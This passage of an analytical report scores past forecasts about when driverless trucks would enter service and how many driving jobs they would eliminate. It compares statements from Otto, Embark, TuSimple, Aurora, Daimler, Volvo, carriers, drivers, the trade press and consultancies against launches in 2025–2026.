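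Embark, the start-up that later sent a truck from Los Angeles to Florida, was vaguer. In February 2017 its chief executive, Alex Rodrigues, would not give a specific date for commercial use but put it "much closer to now than a decade from now", according to Transport Topics' *Tech Startup Joins Push for Driverless Trucks*. Taken literally, that means before February 2022. Rodrigues also said Embark, which had driven about 10,000 miles, would have to test for millions of miles before running a truck with nobody in it. In October 2021, Embark planned to launch its software in 2024, as Li (2021) reported for the US Chamber of Commerce. That was seven years after Rodrigues's statement and later than he had forecast. The company was sold in 2023.

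The table shows how late each dated forecast was, counting from the last date its wording allows, which favours the forecaster. For paid service, the delay is counted to April 2025, and using the stricter date of July 2026 would add 15 months. Measuring this way also favours Otto, Starsky, Embark and TuSimple, because none of them ever ran a regular driverless service in the United States.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Event | Slip in years |
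|---|---|---|---|
| Ron, Otto, 8 August 2016 | "start deploying the technology commercially in the next couple years" | Paid service | 6.7 |
| Ron, Otto, 19 August 2016 | Would start deploying fleets by early 2017 (paraphrase) | Paid service | 8.1, or about 1 if safety drivers are allowed |
| Seltz-Axmacher, Starsky, February 2017 | "remove human drivers from certain vehicles by the end of the year" | Empty-cab run | 1.5 |
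| Same | Same | Paid service | 7.3 |
| Rodrigues, Embark, February 2017 | "much closer to now than a decade from now" | Paid service | At least 3.2 |
| Ron, Otto, March 2017 | Driverless trucks routine on US freeways within a decade (paraphrase) | Paid service | −1.9 |
| Same | Same | Fleets of thousands | Open until March 2027 |
| TuSimple, September 2017 | Commercial service between Tucson and Phoenix in 2019 | Paid service | 5.3 |
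| Price, TuSimple, December 2017 | "driver-out in the 2020 timeframe, at least in limited areas" | Empty-cab run | 1.0 |
| Same | Same | Paid service | 4.3 |
| Seltz-Axmacher, Starsky, June 2019 | 25 driverless trucks by 2020 | Paid service with a small fleet | At least 5 |
| TuSimple, August 2019 | 1,500 trucks by the end of 2021 | Large fleet, if driverless | At least 4.9 |
| Lu, TuSimple, October 2019 | "on track for a 'driver-out' demonstration in 2021" | Empty-cab run | 0 |
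| Price, TuSimple, October 2019 | Factory-built trucks in 2023 | Trucks on sale | TuSimple never sold one |

The companies' predicted wait for driverless trucks hardly shrank over time. Starsky predicted in February 2017 that it would take drivers out of its cabs in ten months, and in June 2019 that doing so could take as much as 18 months more. In both 2017 and 2019, TuSimple predicted that it would run trucks without a driver in two to three years. Car companies made similar errors. Jungblut, Grube and colleagues (2024), in *Automated and Connected Driving*, found that Nissan, Ford, and Audi with its partner Nvidia had predicted highly or fully automated cars by the early 2020s, and that newer forecasts put full automation at least another decade or two away.

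### Developers who were more careful

Some developers gave no date, and at least one founder publicly lengthened his estimate.

Levandowski left Uber in 2017 and founded Pronto AI, which offered driver-assistance systems to truck fleets. In May 2019 he told Roberts (2019), in *Q&A*, that he had once assumed the industry would go straight to Level 4, but that it now looked likely to take "a lot longer". He said driverless trucks would still come faster than many people expected, though not "as fast as many of us early developers initially thought". He also expected it to be a very long time before robots drove more trucks than people did. He said this less than three years after the target of thousands of testers. His new caution also suited his business, since a long wait for Level 4 would give Pronto more time to sell driver assistance.

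Don Burnette, another Otto founder, gave few details when he started Kodiak, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Otto Co-Founder Launches New Autonomous Truck Startup Company* (2018). A year later, Kodiak said it would not run a truck without a person behind the wheel until it had proved that its trucks were safer than a human driver, but it gave no date. Even so, it thought its approach put it in a position to be the first to deploy the technology commercially at scale.

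Waymo did not give a date either when it announced its truck tests in March 2018. It wrote that almost a decade of work on passenger cars had given it "a head start in trucking" (Waymo, 2018). Burnette disagreed that year, arguing that highway trucks and city cars differ so much that forcing them to share software holds both back. Waymo gave up on trucks in 2023 to concentrate on robotaxis, so its withdrawal doesn't show who was right.

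Tesla and Plus add little to the comparison. When Tesla unveiled its electric Semi in November 2017, it promised production in 2019, but the first customers received theirs in December 2022. That delay of about three years was for a truck with a driver. Plus's 2027 target for driverless trucks can't be judged yet.

Embark became more cautious about the long run even as it worked towards a launch. In a 2019 podcast interview, 20VC's *Why Self-Driving Is Still Under-Hyped in The Medium To Long Term*, Rodrigues expected self-driving vehicles to be widely deployed in 10 to 15 years, according to a summary by Deciphr. That forecast, for 2029 to 2034, could easily turn out to be right, although Embark itself didn't last that long.

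These cases make technology insiders as a group look less reckless than they do in the table. But they don't show that the careful companies were more accurate, because a company that names no date can't miss it. Kodiak's condition could not have turned out wrong, whether its trucks were ready in 2021 or 2041.

### Did Aurora's dates get better as the launch approached?

Aurora is the best test of whether forecasts improve as the event gets closer, because it gave several dates for the same event and then made it happen. At first it was one of the cautious developers. Safe Home Alabama's *Trucks Move Past Cars on the Road to Autonomy* reports that Aurora's executives had "steadfastly refused" to give a timeline for their software before they began to say that trucks would be on the road in 2023 or 2024.

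In the summer of 2021, as it prepared to go public, Aurora planned to launch its driverless truck service in late 2023. A year later it moved the launch to 2024. In October 2024 it moved the launch again, to April 2025, and it met that date. The table scores each date against both the April 2025 launch and July 2026, when trucks with no observer went into service.

| When Aurora gave the date | Date given | Slip to April 2025 | Stretch | Slip to July 2026 | Stretch |
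|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | End of 2023 | 1.3 years | 1.6 | 2.6 years | 2.1 |
| Summer 2022 | End of 2024 | 0.3 years | 1.1 | 1.6 years | 1.7 |
| October 2024 | April 2025 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 years | 3.5 |

Aurora's predicted launch dates were off by 16 months, then four months, then not at all. However, the improvement between 2021 and 2022 is weak evidence of foresight, because both dates were almost two and a half years ahead when Aurora gave them. By its own estimate, the launch was no closer after a year of work, and a company that always predicts a launch in two and a half years will eventually be right. Aurora did better after the summer of 2022, when it stopped moving the date back a year for each year that passed. Its final delay was about four months.

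The July 2026 figures are less favorable. The slip still fell, but the stretch for the last forecast rose to 3.5 because Aurora expected to wait six months and waited 21. How much of this to hold against the company is debatable, since the observer came back at PACCAR's request. But a forecast of a working service should allow for the partners whose consent the service needs, and a company so close to launch could have foreseen a truck maker's concern about prototype parts.

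Kodiak switched from stating conditions to giving dates once it was closer to running trucks without drivers. *Kodiak Leads the Charge in Self-Driving Trucks* (Hope, 2024) reported that at the start of 2024 the company was preparing for driverless tests that year. Kodiak began driverless operations in 2024, but in the oilfields and not on the highway, according to Fleet Owner's *Autonomous spotlight on Kodiak AI* (2026). By the middle of 2026, 35 of its trucks were running in the oilfields with nobody in the cab.

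Kodiak has promised a highway service by the end of 2026. Its safety case was 84% complete in February 2026, 86% in April, 91% in July and 93% at the end of August, according to company progress reports covered by Heavy Duty Trucking. At that average rate, Kodiak would finish it in late January 2027. The company could still meet its date if the work sped up, as it did after April, and a delay of a few weeks would be much shorter than those of 2016 and 2017.

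## What did truck makers, carriers, drivers and the trucking press expect?

Truck makers, carriers and the trade press mostly expected driverless trucks to arrive later than the start-ups did. The few dates they gave for a first service were usually within about three years of the actual date. They were less accurate when they predicted that something would never happen or that trucks would travel in platoons first.

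### Daimler

In July 2014, Daimler Trucks showed a prototype called the Future Truck 2025. Evan Lockridge (2014) reported in *Daimler Trucks Unveils Long-Term Plan for Autonomous-Driving Trucks* that Wolfgang Bernhard, who ran the truck business, said a launch was "conceivable by the middle of the next decade" if lawmakers acted quickly. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Bernhard hoped to sell the system, called Highway Pilot, as an option by 2025.

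Bernhard was forecasting a truck that still had a driver. Highway Pilot would drive at up to 85 kilometres an hour while the driver sat back from the wheel and did other work. Daimler said a driver would always be on board and would handle the roads at each end of the trip.

Even this modest forecast failed. In January 2019, Daimler Truck (2019) announced that it would skip Level 3 because the benefits to customers did not cover the cost. A Level 3 truck still needs an alert driver, so it saves little in wages.

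Bernhard was also wrong about whether autonomous trucks or cars would come first. Fortune (2015) reported that in May of that year he said trucks would probably reach the roads first, because highways are simpler than city streets and truck operators had more to gain. Michael Fleming, who ran Torc, told Heavy Duty Trucking around the time of its 2019 deal with Daimler that the technology would move into trucking much faster than into taxis over the next decade. But Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, four and a half years before Aurora hauled its first driverless loads.

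Derek Rotz, a Daimler engineer who helped develop the Freightliner Inspiration Truck, made the company's most sceptical forecast. In 2017 he told the Financial Times that he did not expect trucks with no driver at all within his lifetime, according to FreightWaves' *Debunking Rolling Stone's "Death of the American Trucker"*, published in early 2018. "Lifetime" is a paraphrase; FreightWaves quotes him as saying, "That's quite frankly something that we are not looking at." He may still be right if he meant trucks that can go anywhere in any weather, but he was wrong within about eight years if he meant any truck in regular service without a driver.

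Martin Daum, the head of Daimler's truck business, was more careful. Gardner Business Media's *Daimler Urges Caution In Rolling Out Self-Driving Highway Trucks* reported from another Financial Times interview that in June 2018 he put even limited highway use of driverless trucks at least five years away. Daum expected the first ones to follow a human-driven leader in a platoon, with lone trucks taking longer. He was right about the wait, which was nearly seven years, but lone trucks came before platoons.

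Seven months later, Daimler said it would spend €500 million to bring Level 4 trucks to the road "within a decade", on set routes between hubs. Daum called this an aspiration and warned that the timing might not be precise, according to NZ Trucking's *Boldly FORWARD*. *Torc's Fleming* (Lockridge, 2020) reported that Daimler and Torc still refused to set a hard date in September 2020. Fleming said that promises of commercial self-driving trucks within one year would not come true, or not safely. Daimler Truck now plans to enter the US market in 2027, which would meet the target it set in 2019 more than a year early.

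Within two years, people at Daimler had predicted that driverless trucks were more than a lifetime away, more than five years away and less than ten years away. These predictions differ partly because they were about different events. Daum was talking about platoons in 2018 and about trips between hubs in 2019. But Daimler also changed its plans. In 2017 Rotz was describing his employer's work at the time, which he presumably knew well, but he could not know that the company would put half a billion euros into driverless trucks by January 2019.

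As an insider, Rotz knew about Daimler's current project but much less about what its rivals, or its own board, would do next. An insider's forecast can therefore be partly a statement of company policy and may go out of date when the policy changes. It makes more sense to score each Daimler forecast by speaker and date than to treat the company as having one opinion.

### Volvo and Navistar

Volvo's most confident forecast was about platoons. In May 2015 Göran Nyberg, president of Volvo Trucks in North America, expected them on American highways soon (Transport Topics, *First Truck Platoons in United States Only a Few Years Away*). Volvo also backed the start-up Peloton Technology, whose chief executive said in October 2016 that it would bring two-truck platoons to American highways the next year (Transport Topics, *Panel Says Platooning Is Near, Driverless Trucks Far Away*, 2016).

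Platooning was a much easier goal than a driverless truck, because each of Peloton's trucks would have had a driver. Yet it never became an ordinary service in the United States. Daimler found in tests that platooning saved less fuel than expected even in perfect conditions, and that the savings shrank further when the trucks separated and had to speed up to reconnect. It concluded in 2019 that platooning had no business case on long American routes.

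Volvo's executives were more cautious about removing the driver. Torbjörn Holmström, its chief technology officer until late 2016, told Vieira, an editor at LSE Business Review, in May 2017 that he expected the technology to reach the public within 5 to 10 years, and full autonomy in all kinds of operation around the middle of the 2020s. Aurora's launch fell within the 5 to 10 years. His date for full autonomy has passed, and no developer is close to a truck that can handle every kind of operation.

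Lars Stenqvist, Holmström's successor, gave no date that September. He told Cullen (2017), in *Gauging the Tech that Will Drive the Future of Trucking*, "I don’t know what the future will look like". He expected trucks to need less and less from their drivers.

In November 2017 Volvo showed a concept truck in Beijing that could drive itself between hubs. Martin Lundstedt, the group's chief executive, said the technology "may be years away from production", according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo Demonstrates Autonomous Truck Technology* (2017). He told Wang in *Volvo CEO* that autonomous vehicles would enter service within five years, starting in closed areas such as mines and ports, but that fully automated vehicles would probably take more than ten years to reach the road. He thought liability and regulation might take longer than the technology.

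If Lundstedt meant a first highway service, he was too pessimistic by at least two and a half years. Regulation was not the main obstacle in Texas, which had legalised driverless vehicles a few months before he spoke. Volvo Trucks gave no date in March 2018, when Nyberg said the timing depended on regulation, infrastructure, safety standards and demand.

By October 2026 Volvo's trucks, running Waabi's software, were hauling paid freight between Dallas and Houston, but an observer still sat in the driver's seat, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (2026).

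Navistar, which makes International trucks, went from caution about driverless trucks to a firm date for them in three years. Its chief executive, Troy Clarke, told a Senate committee in September 2017 that large-scale displacement of drivers was unlikely "especially in the short and medium term" (Transport Topics, *Drivers Remain Essential Amid Autonomous Technology, Trucking Execs Tell Senate Panel*). He described a driver who would sit at the controls and monitor several platooning trucks (FleetOwner, *Senate told of safety, efficiency benefits of autonomous trucks*, 2017).

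In 2020 Navistar and TuSimple announced that they aimed to start producing a Level 4 truck by 2024, but they never did. Navistar, now called International Motors, later began supplying the tractors that Aurora runs without an observer.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bernhard, Daimler, 2014 | Highway Pilot on sale by 2025, with a driver on board | Missed; Daimler abandoned Level 3 |
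| Bernhard, Daimler, May 2015 | Autonomous trucks on the road before cars | Wrong for driverless service |
| Holmström, Volvo, May 2017 | First public use in 5 to 10 years | Right; the range included April 2025 |
| Same | Full autonomy in all operations by the mid-2020s | Missed |
| Rotz, Daimler, 2017 | No trucks without a driver in his lifetime (paraphrase) | Wrong if service on some highways counts |
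| Lundstedt, Volvo, November 2017 | Fully automated vehicles on the road in more than 10 years, probably | Too pessimistic by at least 2.5 years for a first service |
| Daum, Daimler, June 2018 | At least 5 years before limited highway use | Right; the wait was 6.8 years |
| Daimler, January 2019 | Level 4 trucks on the road within a decade | Open until January 2029 |
| Navistar and TuSimple, 2020 | Level 4 truck in production by 2024 | Missed |

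These results use Aurora's April 2025 launch as the arrival date. With the stricter date of July 2026, Holmström's range still includes it and Lundstedt's error falls to 1.3 years.

### Carriers

The carriers' main lobby, the American Trucking Associations, repeatedly said drivers would stay. Its president, Chris Spear, told the Senate hearing, "We will continue to need human beings in the cabs of our trucks". He and Clarke compared the driver of the future to an airline pilot, who manages a trip while the plane does much of the flying. Spear told House members that trucks would always need drivers for city pickups and deliveries, according to Transport Topics' *ATA President Chris Spear*.

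The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI, 2016), a not-for-profit body that carriers had asked to study the subject, published the industry's fullest assessment of automated trucks in November 2016. ATRI expected automation to make trucking safer and more productive. It argued that a truck could operate without a driver only if it could reach its destination in bad conditions and on every type of road. Heavy Duty Trucking's *ATRI Report on Autonomous Vehicles Examines Industry Concerns* (2016) described that ability as "a long ways off". Overdrive reported that ATRI told drivers not to worry about their jobs, since automated trucks would still need a person in the cab.

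ATRI was right that a truck able to go anywhere was far away, but its argument assumed that the same truck must make the whole journey. Hub-to-hub trucking doesn't require that, so companies could take the driver out of the highway stretch without waiting for such a truck. ATRI saw the main benefit of Level 4 as letting drivers rest while the truck drove, so that they could spend more time at home.

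One executive, Woodruff of the large carrier J.B. Hunt, did distinguish between routes, telling an industry audience that he thought autonomous trucks would probably haul freight long distances while people drove the regional and local stretches. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that he still considered large job losses "decades away". The split he expected is close to the situation in 2026, but it will be years before his jobs forecast can be judged.

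### Drivers

Long-haul drivers disagreed with one another about as much as the executives did. The best evidence comes from *How Do Workers Perceive the Risks from Automation* (Shoag, Strain and Veuger, 2021). Field staff approached 1,237 long-haul drivers at truck stops in Oklahoma City, Lafayette in Louisiana, and Beaumont in Texas, and 506 gave a valid email address. The researchers invited those 506 to take an online survey, but only 123 responded and 96 finished it. The paper dates the fieldwork to 2019, but the weekdays it gives match the calendar for summer 2018.

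About 44% of respondents were very or somewhat worried about driverless vehicles, and only about 5% were enthusiastic. About 56% expected driverless vehicles to dominate the roads within 50 years, and about 24% expected "a lot fewer" trucking jobs within ten years.

Chance alone could shift these percentages by up to about nine points in a sample this small. The results also leave out nine in ten of the drivers approached, and those who answered may have cared more about the subject than those who didn't. We can conclude from the survey that drivers were divided, but not exactly how many were on each side.

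The drivers who did not expect a large fall in jobs look right so far, since employers reported more drivers in 2024 than in 2018, but the ten-year period doesn't end until 2028. The forecast about dominance covers all vehicles and runs until about 2068, so it is too early to judge.

Shoag and colleagues found that drivers who were "very concerned" about automation were more likely than others to say they would invest in trucking by seeking extra licence endorsements or buying a truck. They counted drivers as very concerned if they were very worried, expected driverless vehicles to outnumber human drivers within ten years, or expected a sharp fall in jobs. The researchers attribute the pattern to drivers competing harder for the remaining jobs when they expect fewer of them, especially if they overestimate the cost of retraining. In their model, drivers would rather take a 50% chance of keeping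 a trucking job than go to community college, because trucking pays so much better. A driver who bought a new truck in 2018 therefore did not necessarily expect driverless trucks to fail. However, the survey evidence for this pattern is thin, because only 29% of the 123 drivers, or about 36 people, were very concerned.

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) represents drivers who run their own trucks. In January 2019, its magazine, Land Line, published *The autonomous vehicle industry grows as the world watches*, which noted that most companies said they did not want to replace drivers, but that the size of their investments suggested otherwise. Land Line still did not expect driverless trucks soon. It mocked a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that they would haul freight from door to door on all kinds of roads as early as 2027: "I'll keep my money under the mattress,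 thank you." That doubt looks likely to prove right. Land Line was less sure about McKinsey's forecast of driverless trucks on interstates only between 2025 and 2027, which Aurora met.

### The trade press

The trade press mostly repeated dates that other people had predicted. Twelve articles from five titles, published between 2014 and 2020, contain an outlook that can be checked or at least classified. The sample is small and not random, and interested parties publish two of the titles. The American Trucking Associations publishes Transport Topics, and OOIDA publishes Land Line.

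When journalists gave their own views, they were usually vague about timing. Jack Roberts, who covered technology for Heavy Duty Trucking, wrote in December 2016 that new technology would change trucking faster "than most American truckers are prepared for" (Roberts 2016, *The Future Revealed*). That year, Daimler's demonstration of a platoon on the autobahn and the start-up Nikola's prototype electric truck had convinced him. Daimler gave up on platooning just over two years later, and Nikola went bankrupt in 2025.

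Roberts was more cautious about driverless trucks themselves. *Self-Driving Trucks and the Platooning Stepping Stone* (Deborah Lockridge, 2016) quotes him saying at an industry panel in October 2016 that there would be no "quick jump to full automation any time soon". In December 2017, in *Looking Forward and Backward* (Roberts, 2017), he was still waiting for someone to attempt an autonomous coast-to-coast drive. Embark made the first attempt within weeks, with a safety driver.

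In early 2018 FreightWaves was sceptical about job losses, arguing that nobody knew what automation would do to trucking or when. A year later it ran a report on Daimler's ten-year plan under the headline *Daimler is just one step away from fully autonomous semi-trucks*. FreightWaves reasoned that Level 4 is next to Level 5 on the engineering scale, so Daimler was "within striking distance of full automation". But the levels are categories, and the work needed to move between them varies greatly. The trucks Daimler was about to sell were Level 2.

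In FleetOwner's *Predicting an electric future is a risky business* (August 2020), Michael Roeth, who directs a freight-efficiency council, mentioned an MIT brief that put widespread autonomous driving at least a decade away. He did not endorse the estimate, writing that such predictions were about as reliable as weather forecasts. He noted that steam-train makers had failed to see how quickly diesel would replace steam.

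| Title and date | Outlook | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy Duty Trucking, July 2014 | Highway Pilot by the mid-2020s | Repeated company date | Missed |
| Transport Topics, May 2015 | Platoons in a few years | Repeated company date | Missed |
| Transport Topics, October 2016 | Platoons near, driverless trucks far off | Repeated company views | Wrong on platoons, right on driverless trucks |
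| Heavy Duty Trucking, November 2016 | Removing the driver "a long ways off" | Carriers' doubt | First service 8.4 years later |
| Heavy Duty Trucking, December 2016 | Change faster than truckers expect | Own judgement | Too early |
| Transport Topics, September 2017 | Drivers remain essential | Carriers' doubt | Right so far |
| Heavy Duty Trucking, December 2017 | The future is "rushing at us" | Own judgement | Too vague to score |
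| FreightWaves, early 2018 | Effect and timing unknown | Own judgement | Sound, but not a forecast |
| FreightWaves, January 2019 | Level 4 within a decade | Repeated company date | Open, but the headline was misleading |
| Land Line, January 2019 | No door-to-door driverless trucks by 2027 | Own judgement | Right so far |
| FleetOwner, August 2020 | Predictions are unreliable | Own judgement | Not a forecast |
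| Heavy Duty Trucking, September 2020 | No hard date, but within the decade | Repeated company date | Open |

Five articles gave the publication's or columnist's own judgement, but none of them predicted a year. Land Line came closest, by rejecting a year that someone else had predicted. The companies made the dated predictions, including the ones that proved wrong.

### How well did the sceptics do?

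The sceptics' safest claim, that the industry would still need drivers, proved correct, and driver numbers rose over the decade. They deserve only modest credit for it, because it would have been true even if driverless service had started in 2020. Even a successful service would have taken many years to replace a large share of drivers.

The absolute claims were wrong. Mogg (2026) reported in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* that by October 2026 some of the trucks on Texas roads had no backup driver. That contradicts ATRI's assurance that automated trucks would still need a person in the cab, and the plainest reading of Rotz's statement.

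Spear's "always" claim about city deliveries is harder to judge. Gatik's driverless grocery trucks were already an exception, though only on one short loop. The claim was still accurate for most city freight in 2026.

A prediction of "never" can't turn out to be too early, and its error can stay hidden for years. Rotz looked wiser than Otto's founders in 2020, when Otto's deadlines had passed and no driverless service existed. But Otto's error can be measured in years, unlike the error in a literal "never."

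### The practical knowledge behind the doubts

People in trucking knew that much of a driver's work is not driving. ATRI listed dealing with customers, looking after equipment, managing the route and complying with regulations. Spear pointed out in House testimony that trucks also carry livestock, liquids, hazardous materials and oversized loads, over all kinds of terrain and in all weather. These facts helped the sceptics predict that jobs would last, but they were less useful for predicting the first driverless service, because a developer could choose ordinary trailers on a few suitable highways and leave everything else to people.

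**Loading and local driving.** Developers mostly avoided loading and local driving at first by running trucks between depots. Even Torc's Fleming, who expected hub-to-hub trucks within ten years, told Focus on Transport that drivers "do much more than just drive". By 2026, though, Volvo's trucks were delivering directly to customers' facilities, so people no longer did all the local driving.

In 2020 Peter Vaughan Schmidt, who ran Daimler's autonomous group, raised doubts about inspections and breakdowns. He asked who would check the tyres and trailer before a trip and who would know if something went wrong on the way. Fleming gave the example of a police officer directing traffic around a crash. The truck would stop safely and send video to a remote worker, who would interpret the officer's signals and tell the software what to do next. Aurora later ran into similar problems with warning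 triangles and PACCAR's prototype parts.

Fleming also said that retrofitting existing trucks was "not commercially viable". The trouble with the prototype parts partly supports this, but Aurora's trucks that run without observers are also International tractors that Roush fits with Aurora's equipment. Whether they will make money is still unknown.

Bad weather limited the early service but did not stop it. Aurora's trucks were running in rain and fog by early 2026. Snow and ice are a harder test, but they are rare on the southern routes.

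**Roads.** ATRI considered infrastructure the biggest hurdle, since potholes and faded lane markings could disrupt automated driving. At the 2016 panel, Sean Waters of Daimler said the Inspiration Truck prompted its driver to take over when the markings disappeared, and pulled over if the driver did not respond. Levandowski, the Otto co-founder, replied that correctly painted lanes mattered but that roads did not need massive investment in equipment to communicate with trucks. He was right, at least for the southern interstates, where Aurora launched without waiting for the public works that ATRI wanted.

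**Thin margins.** Carriers typically keep only a few cents of each dollar they earn, so technology that works may still be too expensive for them. Waters said that Daimler did not know what its system would cost, and that there was a "huge difference between three concept trucks and going to full production". Reports of ATRI's study differed, putting the extra cost per truck at up to $23,400 or about $30,000, and ATRI did not calculate whether the investment would pay off. Cost also ended platooning and Highway Pilot, although both worked in demonstrations. At the end of 2026, it was still unclear whether driverless trucks would be worth their cost. Aurora had customers, but its losses were far larger than its revenue.

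## What did consultancies, banks and think tanks forecast?

Consultancies came close on when driverless trucks would first work on highways. McKinsey's 2018 estimate of 2025 to 2027, for example, includes the actual date. This group's job-loss figures seem much less accurate, but the most alarming one, up to 4.4 million truck-driving jobs lost by 2030, described a scenario in which driverless trucks spread very quickly, not a forecast. Many people who quoted it left out that condition.

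### When would the trucks arrive?

The German consultancy Roland Berger (2015) predicted in January of that year that trucks would need a driver in the cab for at least another decade. Aurora hauled its first driverless loads ten years and three months later. But Roland Berger was wrong about the reason. It thought the technology was almost ready and the law was the main obstacle, but Texas legalised driverless vehicles in 2017 and developers still needed another eight years.

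Roland Berger's *Automated Trucks* (2016) estimated how quickly each stage of automation would pay for itself, but gave no dates for the stages. On 2,000-mile trips, a Level 3 truck would cost $13,100 extra, save about $2,400 a year and pay for itself in five and a half years. Daimler abandoned Level 3 in 2019 for much the same reason. A Level 5 truck would cost $23,400 extra, save $72,700 a year, mostly in drivers' pay, and pay for itself in four months.

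Roland Berger estimated savings of only $8,000 a year for Level 4, because it assumed, as ATRI did, that the driver would still ride along and rest.

Stephan Keese, a senior partner at Roland Berger, concluded that driverless trucks would be available well before the industry adopted them. At the end of 2026, the trucks were in as short supply as willing carriers, since Hirschbach alone planned to order more of them than Aurora aimed to have in its whole fleet.

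McKinsey's *Gearing up for growth*, from May 2016, reported that industry experts expected to wait "another ten years" for fully autonomous trucks to be readily available on public roads. That would be May 2026, about a year after Aurora's launch and two months before its trucks began running without an observer. The forecast was very good for the first service but too early for trucks that any carrier could buy.

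The same document also has a chart showing autonomous trucks first entering public roads between about 2023 and 2040, and a cost table that assumes full self-driving in 2025. In that table, the total cost of a long-haul truck falls by 28%, mainly because spending on the driver falls by 81%. But in FleetOwner's *As ZEV adoption cools, truck OEMs look to autonomous and GenAI*, McKinsey partner Rittstieg said that once the cost of the technology is included, the benefit of removing the driver is "not going to be that significant".

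McKinsey also published a broader study in 2016, *Delivering change*, based on interviews with more than 250 decision makers and a survey of over 3,000 consumers. According to a German trade summary, *2025 fährt jeder dritte Lkw teilautonom*, McKinsey expected that by 2025 one in three trucks sold in Europe could drive itself in certain situations. This forecast is hard to score because it could be roughly right if lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control count as self-driving, but Level 3 trucks made up far less than a third of sales.

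In 2018, McKinsey forecast that platooning would come first, followed by driverless trucks on interstates between 2025 and 2027, and door-to-door driverless trucks from 2027. Only the interstate stage has happened on schedule. McKinsey's *Will autonomy usher in the future of truck freight transportation?* later delayed the timeline by two to three years.

The most useful collection of other dates is in the International Transport Forum's *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport* (2017). The Forum is an intergovernmental think tank linked to the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries. Its list included these timetables:

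- In a 2014 survey of 220 self-identified experts at a conference, the median respondent expected Level 4 vehicles on US freeways by 2020, and three-quarters chose a year from 2018 to 2024.
- In 2015, the consultancy PwC expected fully autonomous long-range highway driving to emerge between 2020 and 2025, with manual override until at least 2025.
- In 2015, ERTRAC, a European road research council, put Level 4 commercial vehicles on highways in about 2022 and Level 5 in about 2028.
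- TNO, a Dutch research organisation, argued in 2016 that Level 4 platoons would be possible on all European motorways by 2025.
- The Forum itself had written in 2015 that a highway system needing a driver only to switch it on could be available before 2030.
- Frisoni and colleagues, in a 2016 study, did not expect fully independent driverless operation before about 2035.

Some think tanks mostly repeated the companies' dates. The Center for Global Policy Solutions' *Stick Shift* (2017), funded by the Ford Foundation, cited the developers' most optimistic prediction, that fully autonomous vehicles would be in regular use in as little as three to five years.

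### How many drivers would lose their jobs?

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (December 2016) estimated that self-driving technology could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million American driving jobs. The president's economic advisers multiplied the number of people in each driving occupation by the share of jobs they thought were at risk, based on how much of the work was not driving. For heavy-truck drivers they used 80% to 100%, which gave 1.34 to 1.68 million jobs. For school-bus drivers, who also look after children, they used 30% to 40%.

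The White House number for heavy trucks is about five times Viscelli's narrower count of 294,000. The advisers warned that their total did not subtract new jobs and that the changes might take "years or decades". The estimate gives no date and defines the event loosely, so it measures exposure and can't be scored as a forecast.

In a 2017 report quoted in FreightWaves' *Beyond the headlines*, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that driving job losses would peak at about 25,000 a month, or 300,000 a year, "about 25 years from now", which means around 2042. The estimate covered roughly 4 million truck, bus and taxi drivers.

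Groshen, Helper and colleagues (2018) gave the slowest timetable, in *Preparing U.S. Workers and Employers for an Autonomous Vehicle Future*. Groshen had run the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The team assumed several rates of adoption for cars and trucks and calculated how many driving jobs each would eliminate, allowing for drivers who would have left anyway. They then used the records of people laid off earlier to estimate the effect on unemployment and pay.

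They forecast that 1.3 to 2.3 million jobs would be eliminated over 30 years, with few losses before 2030 and a peak of about 100,000 a year in the 2040s. Each laid-off worker would lose about $80,000 in lifetime income. They noted that these estimates would be too high if adoption were slower. *Is a Driverless Future Also Jobless?*, a 2019 follow-up brief by Groshen, MacDuffie and colleagues, put the peak slightly later, between the late 2040s and early 2050s.

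Securing America's Future Energy (SAFE), an advocacy group that supports self-driving vehicles, commissioned the 2018 study. SAFE's summary of the research, *America's Workforce and the Self-Driving Future* (Montgomery, Mudge and colleagues, 2018), urged policies to encourage rapid deployment. A small and distant effect on jobs supported that argument. This doesn't show that the estimate was biased, and nothing in employment so far suggests it was too low.

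| Report | Paid for or published by | What it counted | Number | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, December 2016 | US government | Driving jobs threatened or substantially altered | 2.2–3.1 million | No date |
| Goldman Sachs, 2017 | Investment bank | Driving jobs lost per year at the peak | 300,000 | About 2042 |
| International Transport Forum, May 2017 | Forum, with money from truck makers, hauliers and unions | Truck-driving jobs made redundant in Europe and the US, if adoption is fast | 3.4–4.4 million | 2030 |
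| Groshen and colleagues, June 2018 | SAFE | Driving jobs eliminated | 1.3–2.3 million in total, about 100,000 a year at the peak | Over 30 years, with the peak in the 2040s |

### The Forum's four scenarios

The International Transport Forum's 2017 report, *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport*, counts as outside commentary but was hardly independent of the industry. Daniel Veryard of the Forum wrote it. The European truck makers' association, the International Road Transport Union (IRU), which represents hauliers, and the International Transport Workers' Federation helped to pay for it and contributed their views. Staff at Volvo and Daimler commented on drafts. IRU's *Recommendations from the report "Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport"* (2017) lists all four organisations as having prepared the report jointly.

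The Forum described four possible futures over the next 20 years:

| Scenario | First driverless trucks on public roads | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Never | None |
| Conservative | About 2030 | Slow, starting on a few long-distance routes |
| Regulated | 2028 | Nearly universal on long-distance routes within three to five years |
| Disruptive | 2021 | Half of long-distance routes at first, then more |

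To calculate the effect on jobs, the Forum divided the projected distance trucks would travel each year by the distance an average driver covers, about 123,000 kilometres a year in the United States. It then reduced the resulting number of drivers by the share of driving that driverless trucks would do in each scenario. Without driverless trucks, Europe and the United States would need 6.4 million drivers in 2030. In the two fast scenarios, Regulated and Disruptive, between 3.4 and 4.4 million of those jobs would be redundant.

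These were not predictions that the jobs would disappear. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, while a scenario like the Forum's is a claim about what would happen if something else did. The Forum wrote that its scenarios were "not probabilistic forecasts", and it never estimated how likely fast adoption was. Without that probability, the scenario can't be turned into a forecast:

expected redundancies ≈ chance of fast adoption × redundancies if adoption is fast

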